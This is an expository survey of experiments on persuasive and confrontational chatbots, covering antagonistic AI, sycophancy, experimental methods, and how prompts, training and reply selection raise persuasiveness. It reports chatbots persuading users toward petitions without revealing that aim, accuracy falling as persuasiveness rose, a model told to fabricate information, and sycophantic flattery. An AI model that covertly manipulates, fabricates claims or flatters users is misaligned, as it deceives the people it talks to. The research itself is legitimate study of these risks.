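# Effects of Persuasive and Confrontational Chatbots on Beliefs and Empathy

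## What persuasive and confrontational chatbots are

A persuasive chatbot is one instructed or trained to change what its user believes, feels or does. A confrontational chatbot openly opposes its user's view. Many chatbots in recent experiments are both, but a chatbot can also persuade through flattery, or contradict its user only to test an idea. Most of these chatbots now run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a given text.

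Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, share the concern that chatbots can spread misinformation and increase hostility between political camps. They also see a chance that talking to a chatbot could make people less extreme and better disposed toward their political opponents. Testing either idea requires knowing what the chatbot did in the conversation, because "confrontational" can describe several different behaviors.

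### From language model to arguing partner

The same model can suggest a recipe or attack a tax policy. It usually becomes an opponent because of its system prompt, a set of hidden instructions for how the chatbot should behave in a conversation. Microsoft's guide for designers, *System prompt engineering*, lists the system's role, its tone and the format of its replies among the things these instructions can govern. Ordinary products also have system prompts. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, its Claude apps begin every conversation with one that encourages the model, among other things, to discuss topics factually and objectively. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

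Experimenters can make a chatbot persuasive by instructing it to argue for a position. The prompt in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) begins "You are a persuasive chatbot" and lists key arguments about recycling or public transport, with supporting facts. The chatbot may introduce at most one new fact per message, and it may end the conversation once it has used all the facts.

The chatbot also needs an opinion to argue against. Hruschka and Appel asked American adults to place themselves on 11-point scales for four disputed issues, including gun regulation and the war in Ukraine, and picked the issue on which each person stood furthest from the middle. The person then explained that opinion in at least three sentences, which became the first message of the chat. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replied with counterarguments. Participants could leave after sending six messages. At every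 turn, the model works from the system prompt and the conversation so far, so unlike a leaflet, it can answer what the person has just written. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Argyle et al. (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and schooling. They compare a prompted model to a well-trained confederate, an accomplice who plays a scripted part in a psychology experiment. The model can vary its arguments in real time while keeping its tone, style and format constant. Experimenters have to check whether a given model follows its prompt. Hruschka and Appel ran their transcripts through software that scores courteous wording and found that the versions of their chatbot differed as intended.

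### One opinion, three replies

In this invented example, a user writes that cities should ban private cars from their centres, because cars injure people and anyone who drives there could take the bus. Three chatbots with different system prompts might reply as follows.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Agreeing | "You're right. Cars have no place in a city centre, and the bus can carry everyone who drives there now." |
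| Opposing politely | "I can see why the injuries weigh with you, and I agree that traffic should fall. But nurses coming off a night shift may have no bus to take. A charge for driving at peak hours might cut traffic without shutting them out." |
| Opposing bluntly | "No. Nurses coming off a night shift have no bus to take, so your claim about the bus is false. A charge for driving at peak hours cuts traffic without shutting them out." |

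Both opposing replies make the same two points, about the night shift and about the charge. They differ in conversational receptiveness, the psychologists' term for wording that signals openness to the other view, such as hedging and acknowledgement. Hedging also softens the content a little, because "may have no bus" is a weaker claim than "have no bus". Any experiment that varies hedging therefore also varies the strength of the claims.

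### Four senses of "confrontational"

A chatbot can confront a user politely or bluntly by taking the opposite position. Such a message is counter-attitudinal, meaning that it opposes what the person already believes. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied the chatbot's stance and its apparent party allegiance separately while keeping its tone civil. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that opposed, balanced or reinforced people's opinions before those people discussed the issue with one another.

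Rudeness is a matter of tone and does not require disagreement. In one dialogue in *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), a chatbot trying to guess a word that a person has in mind makes snarky comments and shows little interest in the game, though nobody has voiced an opinion for it to oppose. Hruschka and Appel's political chatbots all argued against the participant and differed only in manner. Their "unreceptive" version was firm and direct but far from insulting, so its effects are a poor guide to what open hostility would do. A participant in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) who was startled by a chatbot's aggression also distinguished its tone from its content: "Offering better choices is one thing, offering them with that attitude was new".

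A conversation can also be confrontational in its aim. In *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues distinguish arguing to win, where a person wants to beat the other side and has no interest in revising a view, from arguing to learn, where a person wants a more accurate answer. Their experiments, which involved no chatbots, suggest that the aim itself matters. They paired strangers who disagreed on controversial topics for four-minute online arguments, telling some pairs to outperform each other and others to learn as much as they could. Afterwards, the learners agreed less that "at least one side must be wrong", averaging 3.39 on a seven-point scale against 4.24 for the competitors. People who rated the topics without arguing averaged 4.44, close to the competitors, so the cooperative instruction seems to have produced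 the difference.

In a follow-up, 213 people wrote essays for a reader they never met. The gap was smaller but still there (4.33 against 4.76), and the two groups did not differ detectably in their positions or their confidence. These findings may not carry over fully to chatbots, because Fisher and colleagues gave the aim to the participants themselves, while a system prompt gives it to the chatbot they argue with.

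A chatbot's "aim" here means whatever its instructions direct its replies toward, since a language model presumably has no wish to win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives debaters a prompt that makes winning over a judge the primary objective and forbids any concession. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) offers a prompt intended to get the user to think critically. The model plays four parrots: one questions the user's starting points, another rebuts, another offers alternatives, and the last looks for weak reasoning. In the example about cars, a single reply might not reveal which prompt the model had, but the next turn would. If the user answered that her city's buses run all night, the debater would have to raise a new objection, whereas the parrots could grant the point and ask about cities where the buses stop at midnight.

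Attacking the person is different from challenging a belief. "Only someone who has never worked a night shift could think that" adds nothing about cars or buses. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) tried an extreme case, the Yes & Game, on themselves. Its system prompt calls for insults about insecurity, rejection and incompetence, and the player has to accept each one and build on it. One user stated no belief for the model to refute, only puzzlement that a research project had been rejected, and the model replied that "mastery lost in translation is but incompetence".

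### Sycophancy and the "Antagonistic AI" proposal

Confrontational design began partly as a reaction against sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views or conduct whether or not that is warranted. Researchers define sycophancy differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that a popular definition covers only answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue, the model's answer shifts toward it, and the shift makes the answer worse. By that test, the agreeing reply about cars is sycophantic only if the model would have given a different and better answer had the user not shared her opinion. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word itself because a sycophant flatters for advantage and a language model has no advantage to seek, but this objection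 concerns motive and doesn't change the description of the behaviour.

A more practical difficulty is that a courteous chatbot can appear to be giving in to the user. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish substantive sycophancy, in which the model adjusts its judgment to fit the user's, from social sycophancy, which includes validation and excessive praise. They took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selected ones saying that the poster had, and had a model rewrite them more receptively. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, but standard measures rated them as markedly more socially sycophantic. Those measures therefore partly track politeness, and a chatbot could score as less sycophantic just by being ruder.

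In February 2024, Cai and colleagues described commercial language models as servile, agreeable, deferential in tone and unwilling to take strong positions, and asked what might happen if these traits were reversed. They proposed the term "antagonistic AI" for systems that oppose the user or behave in ways such as being rude, dismissive, critical or interrupting. They identified three types, which they acknowledge overlap. In adversarial antagonism, the system plays against the user in a zero-sum game. Argumentative antagonism opposes the user's values, beliefs or ideas, and personal antagonism attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. They treat tone as a separate design choice.

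They expected seven kinds of benefit. Simulated hostility might build resilience, as exposure therapy does, or provide catharsis or entertainment. Harsh feedback might spur personal or collective growth and prompt self-reflection, and a machine playing devil's advocate might strengthen and diversify people's ideas. Shared discomfort might create social bonds, as initiation rites and horror films do. The list does not include empathy for people who disagree, although social bonding is similar.

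The support for these expectations was thin. Cai and colleagues first experimented on themselves. One of them told an antagonistic model about a personal difficulty, got a flippant reply that there were better things to do, and put down the phone. Another found that brainstorming improved with a prompt called Debbie Downer, which makes the model belittle every idea, and kept using it at work. In a worse case, the model Llama 2 told one author that quitting smoking was a stupid idea.

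They then ran a two-hour design workshop with 17 people recruited through university mailing lists and personal networks, most of whom were already enthusiastic about new technology. The participants listed the habits of current AI systems, inverted them, brainstormed where the opposite habits might help people, and split into five teams to invent products. One team imagined an assistant that berates users who are about to overspend on takeaway food, and another designed a simulator in which young LGBTQ+ people could rehearse hostile reactions to coming out. Nobody measured whether the products would work, since they existed only as sketches or prototypes.

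*Antagonistic AI* states in its conclusion that it is not a rigorous study of efficacy, and its recommendations, which start from the user's consent, are for designers who want to explore further. When the authors had an antagonistic GPT-4 criticise their draft, one of its main criticisms was the lack of evidence for the benefits, and they revised the text in response. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of their summary, also titled *Antagonistic AI*, objected that antagonism causes much of the harm that humans do, so building an imitation of it into an AI as a fundamental trait would become dangerous once such an AI was powerful. The 2024 paper is best read as a source of hypotheses, and later experiments have tested several of them in milder form.

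### Opinion, coherence, nuance and empathy

A conversation with a confrontational chatbot can change a person in at least four ways, and one change can occur without the others.

Opinion is where the person stands on an issue. The user who wants to ban cars might rate their support for the ban at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 before the chat and at 7 after it.

Coherence is how well her beliefs fit together, either logically or as reasons for one another. Suppose she rejects the peak-hour charge because it would hurt low-paid workers. A ban would hurt many of the same workers, so her objection to the charge also counts against the ban. She could resolve the conflict by giving up her support for the ban or by accepting the charge. She could also decide that a ban is fairer because the rich cannot pay to avoid it. Her beliefs would then be more coherent, but her support for the ban would still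 be 9.

Nuance is the recognition of considerations on several sides and of degrees of certainty. It differs from moderation, though the two are easy to confuse. The user may stay at 9 while acknowledging that the stranded nurses are a real drawback and that she doesn't know how many there are. A person can also be at 5 without having thought about the matter. Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own belief may be wrong or incomplete, is closely related to nuance, and Hruschka and Appel measured it separately from opinion.

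Empathy here means empathy for people who disagree with the user. Its cognitive part is understanding another person's perspective, such as being able to explain why a night nurse would fight the ban. Understanding the nurse is different from feeling warmth toward her, and the opposite of warmth, coldness or hostility toward people on the other side, is called affective polarization. The user might come to understand the nurse fully and still support the ban just as firmly, or stop supporting the ban and still despise motorists.

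The empathy a chatbot displays is distinct from the empathy its users feel for other people. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) asked 458 participants how empathetic they found their conversation with the chatbot. Their answers describe the chatbot's manner, and participants could give a high rating without changing how they regard other people. In their second experiment, Hruschka and Appel asked people whether they had felt a mutual sense of warmth and concern with the AI and, separately, how warmly they felt toward a person who would disagree with them on the issue they had just discussed.

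## How the effects of a conversation are measured

If the user who wants to ban cars changes her answer from 9 to 7, the chat may not be the reason. She may have ticked 9 in a hurry, or had second thoughts while putting her view into words. Researchers can't observe the answer she would have given at that moment without the chat, but they can assign many people at random to the chat or to some other task and compare the groups. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for political scientists, randomization lets researchers interpret differences between the groups as effects of the treatment, plus some random noise.

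### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed the usual sequence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered three questions about one of ten British policy proposals on scales from 0 to 100, and the average was their opinion score. Software then randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The conversations lasted two to ten turns, and the persuasive ones took a median of 14 minutes. Participants then answered the same three questions again. In September 2026, five to ten months later, the researchers invited them back to answer again.

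Participants can also supply the opinion themselves. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found compelling and to say why. A language model condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). This fits the measure to the person, but the statement often included the evidence the participant had cited, so a lower rating could mean only that the person had given up one piece of evidence while still believing the theory. For 164 participants, the researchers had the model leave that evidence out. Belief in the theory still fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 with the usual statement, a difference that could be due to chance.

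Experiments on nuance and empathy follow the same sequence with other scales in place of the opinion question.

### Why the comparison group also chats

Costello and colleagues analysed only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, and Hruschka and Appel used each participant's most extreme opinion. Both choices make the results prone to regression to the mean. A passing mood or a careless click makes some ratings a little more extreme than the person's usual view, and a second rating tends to be closer to the average. Opinions would therefore seem to soften even without a conversation.

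A comparison group shows how much of a fall in belief could be regression to the mean. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues had 203 people talk to an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. They used three topics so that the result would not depend on the choice of one. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points in this group and by 14.6 points among people whose chatbot argued against the theory, so regression to the mean explains little of the larger drop.

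A neutral chat also takes up time and involves the same fluent, attentive chatbot, which a blank screen does not. But neutral chats vary in how much they challenge the user. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), the firefighter chatbot drew people out with open questions, while the pet chatbot was instructed to debate with users and look for points of disagreement. The pet chatbot in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* had to avoid taking sides. This variation matters in research on confrontation, because a difference between the groups reflects the substance of the political argument if the comparison group argued about pets, but also includes the effect of being contradicted if that group only chatted pleasantly about them.

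Other comparison tasks isolate other parts of the conversation.

| Comparison task | What the difference from a persuasive chat includes |
|---|---|
| No task | Everything about the chat, including the time and attention it takes |
| Neutral chat | The arguments on the issue, plus contradiction if the neutral chatbot never disagreed |
| Essay on the issue | The partner and the counterarguments, since both groups have put their own view into words |
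| Static text with the same arguments | The back-and-forth |

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* used the simplest comparison, a control group that gave their opinions without reading any message. This is adequate when the main aim is to rank messages against one another. Costello and colleagues added a group that read a single static AI message answering their stated reasons, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. The researchers estimated that the message had 79% of the effect of the full dialogue, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may have added a fair amount or nothing. The message was still tailored to each reader. If it had been a generic leaflet, a weaker effect could have come from the loss of either the tailoring or the dialogue.

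### From two averages to an effect

The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' averages after the task:

treatment effect = mean (persuasive chat) − mean (comparison task)

If people who had the persuasive chat average 58 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy, and the comparison group averages 50, the effect is 8 points. To compare it with effects on other scales, researchers divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 25:

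d = (58 − 50) / 25 = 0.32

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chat group scores higher than about 63% of the comparison group. The 8-point difference is an estimate. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, its standard error is 25 × √(2/200) = 2.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13 points.

The value of d depends on which standard deviation researchers divide the effect by. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation of ratings was 15.6 before the chat, because only people in the upper half of the scale could qualify, and 24.6 afterwards. The researchers divided by the average of the two and reported a d of 0.54, but dividing by the first alone would have given 0.70. In the second experiment, they used the standard deviation from before the chat, and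 a difference of about 13 points between the groups gave a d of 0.88. The same difference in a sample with a standard deviation of 25 would give about 0.5. It is therefore useful to read any d alongside the effect on the raw scale.

### Why researchers ask beforehand

Randomization alone makes the groups comparable on average, so a researcher could skip the first opinion question. Asking it makes the estimate much more precise. People differ from one another far more than a chat changes them, and a person's earlier answer predicts much of the later one. Researchers can fit an equation such as this:

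opinion after = a + b × opinion before + effect × chat + residual

"Chat" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for everyone else, and the residual is what the equation doesn't explain. If opinions before and after correlate at r within the groups, the variance of the residual is the original variance multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, that factor is 0.36. The variance in the example drops from 625 to 225, the standard error drops from 2.5 to 1.5 points, and the interval narrows to about 5 to 11 points. The number of participants needed is proportional to the variance, so 36 people now give the same precision as 100 did before. With r = 0.5, the study would need 75.

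Subtracting the first answer from the second is less efficient. If both answers have the same variance and the correlation between them is r, the variance of the change is 2(1 − r) times the variance of a single answer. This is no reduction at r = 0.5, and a reduction to 40% at r = 0.8.

Many researchers avoided the first question for fear that it would distort answers to the second. It might make people dwell on certain considerations, reveal the purpose of the study, or make people want to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies with and without the first question and got largely the same results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, made the same comparison with 13,163 Americans and found that asking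 beforehand made effects slightly smaller. They still recommend it in most cases. By the figures they cite, detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations takes around 1,000 people without the first question and between 200 and 600 with it. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* adds that this gain assumes the design loses no participants.

### Participants who guess the purpose, leave or stop paying attention

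Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want, which is known as a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson tested for this in *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019), repeating five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants. Telling some participants what the researchers were looking for did not change the treatment effects, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not reliably produce demand effects. A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays a suggestion from Sood, who had studied the quality of online survey data, that the participants may not have been attentive enough to act on a hint. A ten-minute argument is harder to ignore than a paragraph in a survey, so these findings may not fully apply to chatbot studies.

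Chatbot studies provide more direct evidence. Costello and colleagues told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If participants had been trying to please the researchers, the warning should have enlarged the effect. Instead, belief fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than the usual 10.9. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence in economics, concludes that good experimental design normally deals with the problem. Where doubts remain, it recommends putting bounds on the possible distortion. For instance, an experimenter can openly ask some participants for high answers and others for low ones to see how far compliance could move the result.

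Dropout is a bigger problem when a chatbot is confrontational, because the people it annoys most may quit, which would make it look more persuasive than it was. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people in the full dialogue left before the final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message and 2.4% of the comparison group. When the researchers included everyone who left and assumed their beliefs had not changed, the dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points relative to the comparison group.

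Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants, and in two of their four studies the dropout rate differed between groups. They therefore computed Lee bounds, which give a lower and an upper limit on the effect. One limit comes from removing the highest scores from the group that kept more participants until both groups have the same dropout rate, and the other comes from removing that group's lowest scores instead. The AI's estimated advantage over human persuaders was above zero at both limits.

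Many experiments only test whether dropout rates differ between groups. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used spoken conversations, lost 29% of the 870 people who passed its first attention check. Its test for unequal dropout gave p = 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which is weak evidence of equal dropout when so many people left. Even equal rates would not prove that the same kinds of people left each group.

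Exclusions before the chat are less worrying. Of the 3,988 people who entered the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 1,290 were included in the final analysis. The largest group removed was 1,828 people who had described no conspiracy belief. The researchers judged this from answers given before the chat, so removing these people keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies only to people who hold such beliefs.

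Inattentive participants make the measured effect smaller, because a chatbot is unlikely to persuade someone who isn't reading its messages. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) recruited 2,361 people for its first study and kept 1,992 after attention and bot checks, screening and dropout. Costello and colleagues also had a language model flag written answers that were incoherent or seemed to come from an AI, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues disabled copying and pasting. Such checks are safest before the conversation starts. If researchers exclude people for careless replies during the conversation, they will exclude more people from the group with the duller chatbot, and the groups will no longer be comparable.

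### Ceilings, repeated tests and disobedient chatbots

A participant who already supports a policy at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points. This ceiling effect can make a persuasive chatbot look weak or one group of people look stubborn. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, and they note that the second group had less room to move. Hruschka and Appel had the chatbot argue against whatever the person believed, which leaves plenty of room to move.

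Testing many outcomes creates false discoveries. If a chatbot has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested whether any individual human was more persuasive than the AI. In one version of the analysis, three of their 318 estimates of human persuaders' effects significantly exceeded the AI's average, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

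One defence is to preregister the study, which means filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Another is to adjust the threshold for significance. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its exit survey, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. For example, p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30 have thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results are significant. The fourth is not, though it would have been if tested alone.

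The chatbot may also fail to do what the experiment requires. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports in how many conversations the assistant argued its assigned side on a universal basic income. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues wanted one version of their AI to write messages as short as a human debater's, about 51 words. Some models wrote more than this and others wrote less, so the researchers adjusted the instructed length daily. If a model had averaged 61 words halfway through data collection, its target for the second half would have become 41.

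Changing one instruction to a chatbot can change several of its behaviours. When Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, its opening messages scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on factual rebuttal and 1.8 higher on stories and metaphors. The experiment therefore compared facts with stories, which is slightly different from comparing facts with no facts.

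In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that because every conversation follows its own course, experimenters control everything except the intervention itself. They studied transcripts from DebunkBot, the chatbot that Costello and colleagues had used in 2024. From a one-paragraph prompt, it produced 1.4 million words, often using techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that the prompt never mentions. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts and model versions, preregister how they will analyse transcripts, and where possible repeat the experiment with other prompts and models. Despite their objection, a randomized experiment still gives a valid average effect of assigning people to a particular model and prompt. It cannot by itself show which part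 of the conversation caused the effect, or whether a later model would have the same effect.

### Do changed opinions predict action?

Most experiments measure only what people say they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, also measured what people did. In two preregistered experiments, they collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each participant rated their support for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare or asylum seekers' right to work, and for the organization behind it. They then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI was instructed to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim, except in the comparison group, which discussed a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

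After the chat, participants could sign the petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points and donations to the organization by 4.9% of a bonus payment, or about £0.08. Participants could also earn more money for the cause by clicking repeatedly on the screen. The chat added 2.3 clicks, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, with 9,950 people, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

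The chats moved both opinions and actions on average. The researchers then tested whether the versions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 versions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of prompt, and 0.18 across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

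Prompting the model to supply facts had different effects on opinions and on signing. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly generated prompts, but it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the random prompts. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for increasing signatures, which rose by 16.2 points. Signing rose by 21.2 points when the model helped people plan when and how they would act, and by 23.7 when it could mix all the strategies. The amount participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on opinions (0.87 and 0.85) but hardly at all with the effect on signing.

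Part of the explanation may be that different people responded on the two measures. Opinions shifted mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. A conversation can therefore change opinions or signatures without changing both. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues checked whether supporters' opinions were already too near the top of the scale to rise further, and concluded that this did not account for the pattern.

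The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than the sample sizes suggest, because each data point is a version of the chatbot, not a person. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5; with eight points, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with values from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The factual prompt did not win more signatures in either experiment. This finding is firmer, and it shows that the chatbot with the largest effect on an opinion scale need not be the one that gets people to act. Participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not hold in ordinary use or for a more demanding action.

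### Comparing AI with human persuaders

If the comparison group talks to a human persuader instead of a neutral chatbot, the difference between the groups measures how much more or less persuasive the AI is than a person. A difference of zero would then mean that the two are equally persuasive, and both could still be very persuasive.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined experiments of this kind. They searched five databases up to May 2025, screened 112 records and included seven studies, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where g is d corrected for small samples and positive values favour the AI. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), had reached a similar conclusion from 121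 experiments with 53,977 people, though they also counted robot journalists and virtual assistants as AI.

The 12 results vary widely around the average. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, meaning that about three quarters of the variation between the results goes beyond what sampling error would produce. The experiments differed in many ways. Some used GPT-3 and others Claude 3.7, a much later model. In seven comparisons people read a single message, and in five they had a conversation. Topics included vaccination, propaganda, public policy and quiz questions. The studies also measured persuasion differently. One recorded whether people chose the answer that their partner recommended, while another asked how effective a message seemed, which a reader can rate highly without being persuaded.

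Neither the model, the format nor the topic explained the variation on its own. Combined, they explained 82% of it, and the AI's results were 0.49 standard deviations worse with single messages than with conversations. Hölbling and colleagues warn that a model with so many factors and so few results may be fitting noise. In their table of studies, all five comparisons with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and all three with Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages about health, so the effect of conversation can barely be separated from the effects of model and topic. The combined analysis also ranks the GPT-3 models above GPT-4, which is unlikely to reflect a real difference between the models.

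In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that current AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When they limited the AI to a debater's writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

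## Why an AI's arguments change opinions

When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to the writing speed and message length of champion debaters, it lost its advantage over them, so the amount it writes seems to matter. But a chatbot that writes more also offers more facts, is more likely to address what troubles a particular user, and leaves that user less time to think of objections. Other experiments have tried to test these factors separately.

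### Model size, training, prompts and personalization

The largest of these is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A typical persuasive conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the control group. The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added to this effect.

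| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in basic training, open models | 1.8 |
| March 2025 release of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 release | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on persuasive dialogues, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
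| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

Researchers often measure a model's size by the computation used in its basic training on text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their open models the same general chat training, so that size was the main difference between them, and the larger ones were more persuasive. Commercial developers train their models further in varied and undisclosed ways, and among those models size made no clear difference. The two releases of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet the newer one moved opinions 3.5 points further. The overall trend predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computation, so later training can matter more than even that large an increase in size.

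The researchers also trained models to persuade. One method, training a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment, hardly helped. In the other, a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. With this method, a small version of the open model Llama persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The method helped commercial models less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

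The researchers compared eight prompts. The basic one, "Be as persuasive as you can", shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and one telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on non-judgmental listening and the exchange of personal experiences. The study tested these techniques only as used by a chatbot, and human canvassers may do better with them.

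Personalization meant giving the model the user's opening rating and written reasons, and in some versions training it on details such as age and party. No version added more than one point. Answering a person's own reasons may still help, because even the chatbots without this information could read what the user wrote during the conversation.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suspected that information was the common factor in these results. They used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion. The correlation across the eight prompts was 0.77, although with so few prompts the true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the randomized versions of the chatbot,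 the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and 75% among commercial models.

The number of claims leaves much of the persuasive effect unexplained. Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness added 2.3 points to the open models' effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims account for roughly 0.35 points of the gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else about the chosen replies, such as better arguments or clearer writing.

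A model with access to web search rated 81% of the chatbots' 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. But the chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the researchers prompted the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the same prompt lowered accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was persuasive, but its accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower than the older release's.

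The researchers then estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the most effective model, prompt and training. They predicted that it would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version.

Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. In one version, the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary factual prompt. This was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all versions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce more evidence may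 run out of good evidence, in which case requiring accuracy would not necessarily make it much less persuasive.

### Is the volume of information a cause?

Prompting a chatbot to supply facts also changes its style and the order of its arguments, so the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion could be misleading. The experiments that compared chatbots with expert humans varied the volume of claims more directly.

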